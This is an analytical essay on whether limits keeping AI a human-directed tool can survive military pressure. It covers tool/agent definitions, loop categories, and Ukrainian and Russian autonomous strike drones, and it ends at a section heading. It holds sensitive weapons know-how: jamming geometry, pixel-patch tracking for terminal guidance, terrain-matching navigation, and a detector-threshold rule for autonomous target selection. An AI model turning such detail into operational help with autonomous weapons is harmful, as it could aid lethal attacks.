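# Military demand for autonomous weapons and cyber operations, and whether tool-only limits on AI can survive it

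## What tool-only limits forbid and how autonomy in weapons is classified

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that informs people or carries out bounded tasks at their direction, without pursuing goals on its own. The usual example is a navigation app, which ranks routes but leaves the driving to the user. An agent is an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal without anyone approving each one. Some writers on AI risk want advanced AI to remain a tool. Their proposals amount to a tool-only limit, which is a law, treaty, policy or contract term that allows tools and forbids or restricts more autonomous systems.

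Limits that keep AI a tool are hard to apply in defence. Having a person approve each step in an office takes some time and adds a salary. In combat, it can lose the engagement, because an enemy has jammed the radio link that carries the approval or because the missile arrives before anyone has read the screen. Whether such limits can survive where removing the human wins fights depends partly on wording, since people use "tool" in at least two senses, and the military terms for autonomy in weapons match neither.

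### Two senses of "tool"

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces the idea of tool AI to Holden Karnofsky, who proposed it in 2011 and 2012 while running the charity evaluator GiveWell. In Karnofsky's version, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including A's probable results and other actions that score well, while the agent executes A. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows it in nearly all existing software, so that one program could run in either mode. For example, IBM's Watson, which answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead have displayed its leading candidate answers with a score beside each.

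Gwern uses the strict form of the tool-only limit, in which the AI classifies, predicts or recommends, and people approve and execute every action. Taken literally, this rules out a good deal of hardware that armies have owned for decades, including homing missiles, which steer themselves.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the non-profit Future of Life Institute, defines the limit differently, rating systems on autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He sees the danger in systems that score high on all three, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). Other systems can count as tool AI, provided their makers engineer them to be controllable to a degree that matches their capability.

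The definitions differ on how to classify a narrow machine that acts alone. Under the strict definition, a small drone whose software can only recognise a tank and dive on it is an agent if nobody approves the dive. Under Aguirre's, the drone has plenty of autonomy but almost no generality, so a tool-only limit of that kind may allow it. The proviso could still rule it out, for instance if nobody could call the drone back. This does not mean that Aguirre advocates such weapons. The essay is about general-purpose AI, and it mainly proposes caps on computing power and strict liability for developers who combine the three properties. A chip small enough to fly on a drone would presumably fall far below such a cap.

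A system whose every action needs a person's approval has low autonomy, so it stays out of the overlap however intelligent and general it is. But a narrow system can also stay out of the overlap while acting without approval. The strict limit therefore forbids everything the looser one does, plus a large class of narrow autonomous machines that includes nearly all the autonomous weapons now in existence.

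Aguirre expects governments to want the full combination. He says nations privately see AGI as a possible revolution in military affairs comparable to nuclear weapons, and that the fear of a rival getting there first drives a race. He argues that they are mistaken because AGI would absorb power instead of granting it to its owner, while secure and trustworthy tools would provide real defence. That argument has some force against a superhuman system that nobody could command, but none against the tank-hunting drone, which gives its owner roughly the advantage it was bought to provide.

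### Whether agents outcompete tools

Gwern thinks a tool-only equilibrium is unstable even in peacetime, partly for economic reasons. A person in the process is slower than the machine, and the gap widens as the machine improves. In high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed. Human involvement can also reduce accuracy. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans picked among moves that the program suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. People who only approve a machine's decisions also lose the skill they would need to reject them, so their oversight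 becomes less effective over time.

The other reason, Gwern argues, is that agents will beat tools even at prediction and inference, the work tools are for, because an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the cutoff on a line that separates two kinds of object. With random examples, it needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reduce its error to ε. If it can choose which example to have labelled next, it can repeatedly halve the interval containing the cutoff, and it needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels. For an error of 1 per cent, that means roughly seven labels instead of a hundred. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict moves from records of human games, and it became superhuman only after playing against itself.

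Gwern also argues that an agent can do whatever a tool does, and sometimes more, because it can always report instead of acting. He says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and a long enough time horizon to benefit from exploring.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disputed the argument about intelligence but not the economic one. He thinks tools and agents specialise. In his view, training a very large model to predict static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence, so models that are not agents will supply most of the intelligence. He calls GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, an "intelligence forklift". It is a text predictor that took 99.9 per cent of the computation, with a light adapter that makes it a usable chatbot.

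If that is right, a tool-only limit need not reduce raw intelligence much. But Barak does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits, or that humans must always be in the loop. The forklift picture also suggests that a limit would be hard to enforce. If the expensive part of a system is a permitted tool and the forbidden part is a small addition, a country can comply for years and then break the rule within weeks. Since GPT-3.5, developers have shifted a much larger share of their computation to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that Gwern had in mind.

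The systems companies have built since also favour Gwern's view. Karnofsky had expected AI to take the tool form because most software works by advising people. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected that advisory software is just the part people notice, citing cars that apply stability control without asking the driver and factory robots that move without first proposing the movement to a worker. When readers revisited the dispute in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), one credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the generative AI boom but thought Gwern was winning, since people were already turning the new models into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that AI companies do this deliberately because their users want agents, and that training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour anyway.

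In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Gwern suggested testing the tool AI proposal by watching drones. A drone with a pilot at the controls corresponds to tool AI, and a drone that carries out a mission by itself corresponds to the alternative. The test was whether, after a decade, autonomous drones had taken over jobs that only piloted ones used to do. If they were killing people, Gwern argued, the proposal would have failed, because people who own a tool will turn it into something else. Late in 2021 Gwern judged the prediction correct, citing a hedged report of fully autonomous drones killing people in Libya and the Pentagon's retreat from promises of human authorisation to principles such as being "traceable".

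This is a fair test of the strict definition. It is a much weaker test of Aguirre's, because the comment labelled the self-directed drone "general AI", and a drone that hunts vehicles is far from general. The claim about a broken promise also has a problem, because the Pentagon's written policy on autonomy in weapons, in place since November 2012, does not prohibit autonomous weapons, though most need a senior review. Whatever officials told reporters, no tool-only limit was in force, so the drone test is evidence of what armed forces do without one.

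### In, on and out of the loop

Military planners classify weapons differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's categories, which depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual target or specific group of targets that a person has selected, so the person is *in* the loop. Fire-and-forget missiles are semi-autonomous. A soldier with a Javelin anti-tank missile locks its seeker on to a vehicle, fires and takes cover, and the missile steers itself to that vehicle.

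An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets while a person *on* the loop watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on American warships works this way in its automatic mode. Its radar detects an incoming missile, its computer assesses the threat and opens fire, and a sailor at a console can stop it.

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, who is then *out* of the loop. One example is Israel's Harpy, which has been in service for decades. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles until it detects a radar signal of the right type, then dives on the source without anyone having chosen that particular radar.

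The steps between these categories are small. A Phalanx moves from on the loop to in the loop when its crew switch off the automatic mode, and a supervised weapon becomes an unsupervised one when the crew stop watching or the link drops. Being on the loop is "a rather disquieting place to be", according to an older Hoover Institution essay on drone pilots, because it is only a step from being out of the loop.

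The idea of a specific target group can also be interpreted broadly. Three tanks in a row are a specific group, but so might be every armoured vehicle in a ten-kilometre square if a commander designates it, even though the weapon would then select most of the individual targets. Because the categories concern only targets, a drone can fly a thousand kilometres without a pilot and still be semi-autonomous, as long as a person chose what it would hit.

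According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or mines. A naval mine explodes without anyone's approval, which puts it about as far out of the loop as a weapon can be, yet it has almost no intelligence. A general-purpose model that drafts a whole air campaign for an officer to sign is not a weapon in the Pentagon's sense. It would have two of Aguirre's three properties, intelligence and generality, and would gain the third, autonomy, if the officer began signing plans without reading them.

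Drafters of a tool-only limit for weapons therefore have to specify which scale it uses. A rule requiring a person in the loop would allow the Javelin but ban the Harpy, and it would ban the Phalanx in its most useful mode. Gwern's definition, read literally, is stricter and would rule out even the Javelin. All three weapons are too narrow to fall within Aguirre's triple overlap. Treaty negotiators would have to write their own definition of lethal autonomous weapons, because no international forum has agreed on one.

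### What a second of human time costs

Gwern's point about slow humans is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to dominate the total. Let the person take a fraction h of the original time, and let the machine's part become k times faster. The whole loop then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

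which approaches 1/h as k grows.

Suppose a loop takes 10 seconds from detecting a target to firing, of which the machine uses 9 and a person 1. If engineers make the machine's part 100 times faster, it takes 0.09 seconds and the whole loop takes 1.09, so the loop runs about 9.2 times as fast as before. The person now accounts for 92 per cent of the time. As long as the person stays and still takes a second, speeding up the machine further can never make the whole loop more than ten times as fast as it was originally.

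The gain from removing the person changes even more. At the start, removing them would have cut the loop from 10 seconds to 9, and few commanders would give up a safeguard for that. After the upgrade, it cuts the loop from 1.09 seconds to 0.09, which makes it twelve times faster. The person still takes one second, but that second becomes a larger share of the loop each time the machine improves.

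This arithmetic matters only when a second can affect the outcome of the fight. A planned strike on a bridge leaves hours for approval, so saving a second gains little. The formula also includes only the delay a person adds, not the mistakes they would have caught. Militaries could instead shorten the second allowed for human approval without removing it entirely. Half a second is enough to tap a button but not to examine a target, yet the tap would satisfy any rule that requires approval without specifying how long the person has or what they must see. Gwern reports signs of this in the American drone programme, where operational pressure was turning human control into a rubber stamp.

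A race for speed can remove automated safeguards as well as human ones. A former trader told the sociologist Donald MacKenzie about a colleague who put a plus sign in a program where a minus should have been. The program doubled and redoubled its positions for 52 seconds before the colleague realised and stopped it. The firm lost $3 million, and another twenty seconds would have bankrupted it. The firm had once used an automated check that would have halted the program much sooner, but had dropped it because it took time and competitors were faster.

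Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters or fear of someone hacking a whole drone fleet could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. Military rivalry adds to that pressure. The Congressional Research Service notes that US officials have said they may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do.

Four pressures push militaries to remove the person: speed, numbers, broken communication links and distance. The formula describes speed. The pressure from numbers is closely related, since one person can direct only so many machines, and a force that buys more drones has to find more operators or give each of them less to decide. Gwern says the US Air Force already found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough drone pilots.

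Requiring a person's approval slows a weapon in the first two situations, but with broken links or long distances it can stop the weapon from working. If an enemy jams the radio, the approval never arrives and the weapon cannot strike. The Congressional Research Service expects militaries to use autonomous weapons in these conditions, because they could operate where communications are degraded or absent. Distance can also block approval, since a vehicle deep under water or far out in space may be out of contact when it has to act. In both cases the weapon may not work unless a person has decided beforehand, and the longer the gap between that decision and the strike, the broader the group of targets the decision usually has to cover.

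## Ukrainian strike drones that finish an attack after the radio link is lost

Pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones in Ukraine routinely lose their radio link. These small drones often carry explosives, and their pilots steer by watching video from the onboard camera. Drones of all kinds have taken over much of artillery's role there. According to Ukrainian defence ministry figures reported by the drone news site DroneXL (2026), drones destroy more than 80 per cent of confirmed enemy targets, and Ukrainian forces recorded 819,737 drone strikes on video during 2025. That share is probably a little too high, because drones film their own attacks, which makes their hits easier to confirm than artillery's.

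Most FPV drones depend on radio, and estimates of the share lost to jamming vary widely. David Hambling reported in Forbes that half or more are lost before they reach the target (summarised in Euromaidan Press, 2025). The New York Times reported that roughly 90 per cent crash short of the target (cited in DroneXL, 2026).

### Why jamming is worst near the target

In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance from its source. A drone's receiver picks up the pilot's commands and the jammer's noise together, and the link fails when the noise is too strong relative to the commands. If the antennas are alike, the ratio of jamming J to signal S is

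J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the drone. Take two equal transmitters and a drone that is 10 km from its pilot and 100 m from the jammer. The ratio of distances is 100, so the jammer's signal arrives 10,000 times stronger, an advantage of 40 decibels.

Radios can withstand some jamming, for instance by hopping between frequencies. Suppose a control link works until the jamming is 1,000 times stronger than the signal. If the pilot is 10 km from the target, the link fails about 300 m from it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by a Washington think tank based on dozens of interviews, describes a similar range in practice, with portable Russian jammers protecting valuable equipment within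 a radius of roughly 200 to 300 m. Making the pilot's transmitter ten times more powerful reduces the 300 m only to about 100 m, because signal strength falls with the square of distance, and the Russians can buy a stronger jammer too.

The video link runs the other way, from the drone to the pilot, so a small jammer beside the target has no such advantage over it. But terrain can cut both links. Over perfectly flat ground, a pilot with an antenna 5 m high has a radio line of sight to a drone at 100 m altitude out to about 50 km. If the drone drops to 2 m, that distance falls to about 15 km, and hills, trees and buildings shorten it further. An attacking drone has to descend, so a pilot striking at long range can lose both links without any jamming. The Gaze, citing Reuters, quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex, who hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 km away and said the drone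 would never have reached it without added guidance.

Delay makes moving targets harder to hit even when the radio link holds. CSIS reports lags of two to three seconds between drone and pilot, and a truck moving at 80 km/h travels about 45 to 65 m in that time.

The drone has to guide itself for a fairly short time. TechRadar reports a cruising speed of 60 to 100 km/h for one $500 model, which would cover the last 300 m in 11 to 18 seconds.

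### How a guidance module works

Terminal guidance means automatic steering over the last stretch of a drone's flight to its target. Ukrainian firms sell it as a module with a camera and a small computer board, which drone makers mount in place of the usual front camera. One of the best known is the TFL-1, made by The Fourth Law, a company Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded in Kyiv in 2023.

The pilot flies the drone to the area manually and searches the video for a target. In the demonstration CSIS watched, the pilot found a moving truck in a zoomed-in part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the onboard software took over flying. One algorithm followed the truck, a second controlled the drone's motors, and a neural network kept updating the truck's outline as it moved.

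A simple tracker of this kind stores the patch of pixels inside the square. When the next frame arrives, it searches near the same spot for the patch that matches best and moves the square there. At 30 frames a second, a truck at 80 km/h travels only about 75 cm between frames, so the search area can be small. The flight software then steers the drone to keep the square in the right place in the picture, so if the truck drifts right, the drone turns right. The tracker and flight software use only the drone's own camera and processor, so the attack continues when the radio link drops.

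Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video of an attack as the pilot saw it. The screen reports a lost signal several times early in the flight. At 56 seconds, the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later it has locked on, the message on the screen changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies toward the target without further input.

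Manufacturers told CSIS that a rival, the VGI-9, is one of the most widely used systems. It adds a PIN, which the pilot enters before each mission so that the enemy can't use a captured drone's targeting function. It also shows the pilot how badly jamming is affecting the link. If the link gets too bad, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is past the jamming. Once the drone has locked onto a tank, a pilot who still has a link can nudge the drone towards a weaker part of it.

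### What the modules cost and how often they hit

The Fourth Law told CSIS that the TFL-1 costs about $50 to $100. DroneXL puts the module at roughly $70, and UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* puts it at $100. In September 2025 the drone maker Vyriy listed a complete FPV with the module at 18,500 hryvnias, then about $448, according to DroneXL (2026). Lock ranges have grown. Soldiers who tried an early version told Le Monde that it could follow a moving target from 400 m, according to RBC-Ukraine. The makers of the Kolibri 10 Advance, a drone certified in July 2026, claim it can lock onto a vehicle moving at 80 km/h from up to 1,000 m away.

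The Skynode S, from the American-German company Auterion, weighs 38 g. DroneXL's *33,000 AI Drone Kits Supercharge Ukraine's Battlefield Edge* (2025) repeats claims that it can lock onto a target from up to 1 km away, with a hit probability of up to 90 per cent. According to UNITED24 Media, the 33,000 kits in the title were mainly for defence against long-range drones rather than attacks on ground targets.

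The number of guided drones has risen quickly. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Kyiv contracted for in 2024, CSIS could identify only 10,000 with AI guidance, about half of one per cent. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) gives the company's own figures for The Fourth Law (TFL) and Odd Systems, a camera maker it had just merged with. By December 2026, they had equipped hundreds of thousands of combat drones, and more than 70 Ukrainian units were using the autonomy systems. The drone figure counts ordinary cameras as well as guidance modules. DroneXL cites an estimate from The Defender, a Ukrainian outlet, that tens of thousands of drones leave the assembly lines each month with a TFL module, which may be a better measure of guided drones alone.

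The hit rates come from people with different reasons to be optimistic:

| Without a module | With a module | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% | Ukrainian operators and manufacturers, to CSIS |
| 20% | 80% | Preliminary data at brigade level, relayed by DroneXL |
| Not given | 2 to 4 times as many hits | The Fourth Law's chief executive, relayed by DroneXL |
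| Not given | 10 hits in 10 trial launches | Early TFL-1 tests, relayed by UAS Vision |
| Around 80% for a skilled pilot with good equipment | "Inconclusive" | A drone unit commander, relayed by Euromaidan Press |

Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data for the TFL-1. Ten hits out of ten is weaker evidence than it seems, since a module with a true hit rate of 80 per cent would get that result about one time in nine.

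Hit rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. The operators' 10 to 15 per cent covers whole missions, including drones that crash before they have a target to lock on to, which a guidance module cannot save. If half the drones never get within lock range, a module that hits 80 per cent of the time after a lock hits on only 40 per cent of launches. That would be two to four times a baseline of 10 to 20 per cent, which is the multiple the company claims, so the 80 per cent and the more modest multiple could both be right.

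A commander has good reason to buy the module without settling this question, even after heavily discounting the manufacturer's figures. The company says the module adds about 10 per cent to the cost of a drone. If an unguided FPV hits 20 per cent of the time, a guided one needs to hit only 22 per cent of the time for each hit to cost the same. At 40 per cent, each hit costs 45 per cent less.

Demand for autonomous features comes partly from jamming and partly from the training time they save. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with these features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV by hand takes long practice. The sceptical commander in the table, who gave the name Michael and led the National Guard's Typhoon unit, thought a good pilot could match the machine. But skilled pilots are scarce, and a module that brings a novice near their standard would be worth having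 even without jamming.

### Lost locks, decoys and poor light

Michael's unit had tried guided drones a couple of times by March 2025. The drones could lock on to a target only when it stood out clearly from its background. Soldiers in woodland were hard to track, especially in summer foliage, and most FPV drones carried low-resolution cameras. Michael thought lock-on would be useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

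These complaints are to be expected when software tracks a target by matching patches of pixels. A green vehicle in front of green trees is hard for the tracker to distinguish from its background. If a branch crosses the square, the software may store part of the branch as the new pattern and follow that instead. Without a link, the pilot cannot see or correct the mistake. The public doesn't know how often a lock shifts to the wrong object because the test data are private.

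Darkness, fog, rain and snow degrade the camera's picture. Thermal cameras work in the dark but cost more. A night version of the Lupynis-10, another Fourth Law drone, sells for 48,000 hryvnias, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*, about two and a half times the list price of Vyriy's guided daylight model. Both armies also put out decoys such as inflatable tanks and fake guns, and a module will fly into an inflatable tank as accurately as into a real one if the pilot picks it. According to CSIS, even a good lock brings the drone only within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin.

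Some of this is out of date. In early 2025 Oleksii Babenko, who runs Vyriy, complained that machine vision was developing more slowly than expected, but by that September Vyriy was mass-producing drones with the TFL-1. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) says terminal guidance spread across short-range FPVs during 2025 and in 2026 reached fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply roads up to about 150 miles behind the front. Axe thinks terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem.

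### Following a chosen target and recognising a kind of target

The pilot decides that the thing in the square is a Russian truck, and the tracker follows it without identifying what it is. Recognition software, by contrast, sorts objects in the camera image into classes, such as tank, truck or person, and scores how well each object fits its class. Its developers train it to do this with labelled pictures.

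The Ukrainian firm ZIR makes a module of this second kind. It detects possible targets by itself and locks on from 1 km. Its target classes include infantry, artillery, tanks and civilian cars, but classifying an object as a civilian car doesn't establish whether an officer or a family is inside.

In practice, firms combine recognition and tracking. A recogniser can draw boxes around likely targets for the pilot to choose from, and it can help a tracker find the edges of a truck. The pilot still chooses the target in both cases, though the boxes may influence the choice.

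If a drone loses both its radio link and its lock, a plain tracker has nothing left to aim at, but software that can recognise trucks could search for the one it was following and might find a different one. The drone would then in effect have selected a target, even though everyone involved thinks of it as finishing the attack the pilot ordered. A rule that permits terminal guidance would need to specify whether the drone may search again after losing its lock, and how far.

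### Fibre-optic cable as the alternative

Pilots can also beat jamming without giving the drone any autonomy. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a spool of glass fibre behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel along the fibre, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates their first use in large numbers to the fighting in Russia's Kursk region from August 2024. Fibre-optic drones can also go where radio drones cannot. A team commander told the Kyiv Independent that they are very good for flying into a shed or hangar to see what is there and strike it at once.

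Fibre-optic drones are limited by weight, reach and supply. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) gives their usual range as 15 to 25 km, though some crews are working towards 50 km. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, so the drone needs a bigger frame or a smaller warhead, and badly wound fibre can snag or snap in flight. One crew commander described making three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that proved defective. An officer interviewed in the same article estimated that fibre-optic models made up no more than 15 per cent of the drones along the front.

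Dimko Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian soldier, wrote in May 2026 that the price of a 50 km spool of fibre had risen from $300 to "easily" $2,500 (DroneXL, 2026). Demand from AI data centres, which use the same bend-resistant fibre, was part of the cause. At those prices, the fibre for a 20 km flight went from about $120, close to the price of a guidance module, to about $1,000, at least ten times the module's price. Zhluktenko also wrote that fibre drones had become less common.

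The defence ministry's figures suggest the opposite. It received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through its procurement agency in 2025, and by April 2026 that year's deliveries had already passed 92 per cent of the 2025 total, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). Both accounts may be accurate, because units buy many drones with their own money and the higher price would affect those purchases first. The ministry had begun adjusting its contracts to cover the higher cost of fibre.

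Fibre-optic drones considerably weaken the claim that jamming forces armies into autonomy. Jamming makes ordinary radio drones unreliable, but a commander can respond by buying either fibre-optic drones or software that finishes the attack. Within about 25 km of the pilot, where most FPV drones fight, fibre lets a person stay in control until impact, and both sides have used it this way on hundreds of thousands of drones. A Ukrainian pilot told Ukrainska Pravda that the Russians seemed to have switched to fibre almost completely.

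At 2026 prices, however, software is much cheaper than fibre. Putting 20 km of fibre on 3 million FPVs a year would cost Ukraine about $3 billion at Zhluktenko's price, while the same number of $70 modules would cost about $210 million. The drones would also need 60 million km of fibre, about a tenth of world production, according to industry figures in Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. The fibre shortage may ease after 2027, which would narrow the cost gap.

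Fibre-optic control doesn't work beyond about 50 km. Azhnyuk announced in July 2026 that an FPV with the company's module had flown 110 km to hit a Russian supply target. Satellite control is a possible substitute at such distances, and Militarnyi reported on 1 December 2026 on an FPV from the firm Ptashka Drones that is piloted through Starlink. The horizon doesn't block a satellite link, and the link is harder to jam from the ground, but it does not reduce the delay in a pilot's reactions, and it makes the weapon dependent on whoever runs the satellites.

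### What pilots still decide

Reporting from 2026 shows pilots doing most of the flying and choosing all the targets. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article in the Norwegian engineering weekly Teknisk Ukeblad, says pilots still fly the drones by hand while neural networks recognise objects and steer the final approach. An Azov corps drone unit that attacks supply roads in the Donetsk region told TWZ, in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that it relies on both the AI tools and the operator. The pilot also picks every target on the newly certified Kolibri, which units can order through a state marketplace. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

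Ukraine's rules currently match this practice. The defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026), though the country has no official policy specifically on autonomous weapons. In the same article, Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. That objection is reasonable when software proposes a target and a person approves it. With a plain tracker, however, the pilot finds the target, judges whose it is and decides to attack, so there is no recommendation to defer to.

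When the radio link is lost, the pilot may no longer be able to call off the attack. A drone that locks on to a truck from 1,000 m away and flies at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to reach it. If a civilian walks up to the truck in that time and the link is down, nobody can stop the attack. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell either.

Under the Pentagon's definitions, an FPV drone with a tracker is a semi-autonomous weapon, like the Javelin missile. It also passes Aguirre's test, because it is narrow and acts alone for well under a minute. Only a literal reading of the strict definition of a tool excludes it. Ukraine would have lost very little so far under a limit that only required a person to choose each target.

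Such a limit would be hard to check. The Fourth Law told CSIS that terminal guidance was the first of five stages. Later stages add bombing runs from which the drone returns, automatic target identification, and flight without satellite navigation. By the last stage, the pilot only launches the drone and marks a point on the map. Much of that is software, which the company has been working to fit on very cheap hardware. An inspector could not tell by looking at two identical modules which one needs a pilot to choose the target and which one searches for targets itself.

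## Russian long-range drones that navigate and select targets without an operator

Ukrainian pilots who use terminal guidance pick the target first and hand over only the last stretch of the flight to software. Some Russian drones now have no pilot from takeoff. They fly tens or hundreds of kilometres without satellite navigation or a radio link, and some appear to search for a target on arrival. The evidence that Russian drones navigate on their own is much better than the evidence that they select targets on their own.

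### Finding the way by camera

A drone without satellite navigation can estimate its position by dead reckoning, which means working out how far it has travelled, and in which direction, from onboard measurements of speed and heading. The estimate gets worse with distance. A steady heading error of one degree puts the drone about 17 m off course for every kilometre flown, or almost 9 km after 500 km.

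Russian engineers have been working to reduce that error in the Geran series, Russia's versions of the Iranian Shahed one-way attack drone. *Ukraine finds US-made navigation sensor inside Russia's new jet-powered drone* (Katola, 2026) reports that a sensor in the Geran-4 limits gyroscope drift. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes government researchers in Kyiv examining a Geran part that measures the Earth's magnetic field, which gives the drone a fixed reference for its heading.

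Better sensors only slow the drift. To correct it, the drone can photograph the ground and look for the same place in a stored map. The software slides a patch of the camera image, I, across the map, M, and scores the match at each offset (u, v):

C(u, v) = Σ (I − Ī)(M_uv − M̄_uv) / (n σ_I σ_M)

Ī and M̄_uv are the average brightness of the patch and of the piece of map under it, σ_I and σ_M are the spreads in brightness, and n is the number of pixels. A perfect match scores 1 and unrelated ground scores close to 0, so the offset with the highest score gives the drone's position. Subtracting the averages lets a photograph from a dull day match a map made in sunshine. Matching is harder in snow or fog, which hide the pattern on the ground, and over open water, which has none.

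*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), an investigation by the Ukrainian open-source research group Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology news site AIN, traces the method to American Tomahawk cruise missiles of the 1980s. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile also uses it, with a unit that weighs about 20 kg and a processor running at roughly 25 MHz. A Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card, can now run it.

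If the drone's position is uncertain by 500 m in each direction and the map has one-metre pixels, there are a million offsets to try. Comparing a patch of 100 by 100 pixels at every offset takes 10 billion multiplications. The Kh-101's processor would need at least 400 seconds to do this and the Raspberry Pi a few seconds, though real systems take shortcuts. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN say Russia packages a computer like the Raspberry Pi as a module called Susanin and fits it to the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood.

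None of this involves choosing a target. When someone has marked a building on a map and the drone finds its way there by matching the ground below to stored data, it is doing what the Tomahawk cruise missile did.

### The V2U

The V2U is a small winged drone with a 3 kg warhead and a range of roughly 40 to 80 km, depending on the source. Ukraine's military intelligence published a breakdown of the drone's parts in June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the agency found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots and machine vision, and described the drone's key feature as the ability to search for and select targets autonomously.

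The agency was more cautious about navigation than about target selection. According to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, it wrote that the single GPS module "probably" meant the Russians had given up on satellite navigation. The greater caution is odd, because circuit boards and sensors reveal more about how a drone navigates than about who picks its targets.

The V2U's software is better evidence. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study by Kateryna Bondar, reports that the drone runs YOLOv5, a widely used open-source object-detection network. YOLOv5 gives each object it detects a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A programmer can turn this into a targeting system by adding one rule, such as to attack the highest-scoring truck above 0.6. With a lower threshold, fewer drones fail to pick a target, but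 more attack the wrong objects.

CSIS also says the V2U recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This seems inconsistent with using YOLOv5, which assigns a class to everything it detects. A drone that dives on anything that moves and stands out is even more dangerous than one that searches for trucks.

UNITED24 Media reports that the drone carries more than 100 GB of visual data, "potentially" enabling it to classify and select targets. Images for navigation would account for that much data by themselves. Uncompressed colour images with half-metre pixels take about 12 MB per square kilometre, so 100 GB covers some 8,000 km², a square about 90 km across. A trained YOLOv5 network needs a few hundred megabytes at most.

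UNITED24 Media says operators could fly early V2Us manually over a Ukrainian mobile network, using a SIM card in the drone. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged in June 2025 that drones of this general kind still needed an operator's guidance and usually some communication. V2Us recovered that June and July had mobile modems, according to CSIS, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have steered them after launch.

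In the best-known V2U incident, in May 2025, seven of the drones left a preplanned mission when they came across a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together, according to CSIS. CSIS takes this as evidence that the drones selected their own targets, but a pilot may have ordered the change, since V2Us recovered over the following two months still had modems. How the drones kept together is also uncertain. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who now advises President Zelenskyy on defence technology, told Espreso that they watch one another by camera. CSIS suggests that painted marks on their wings help, but calls this an inference.

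### Three deaths at a petrol station

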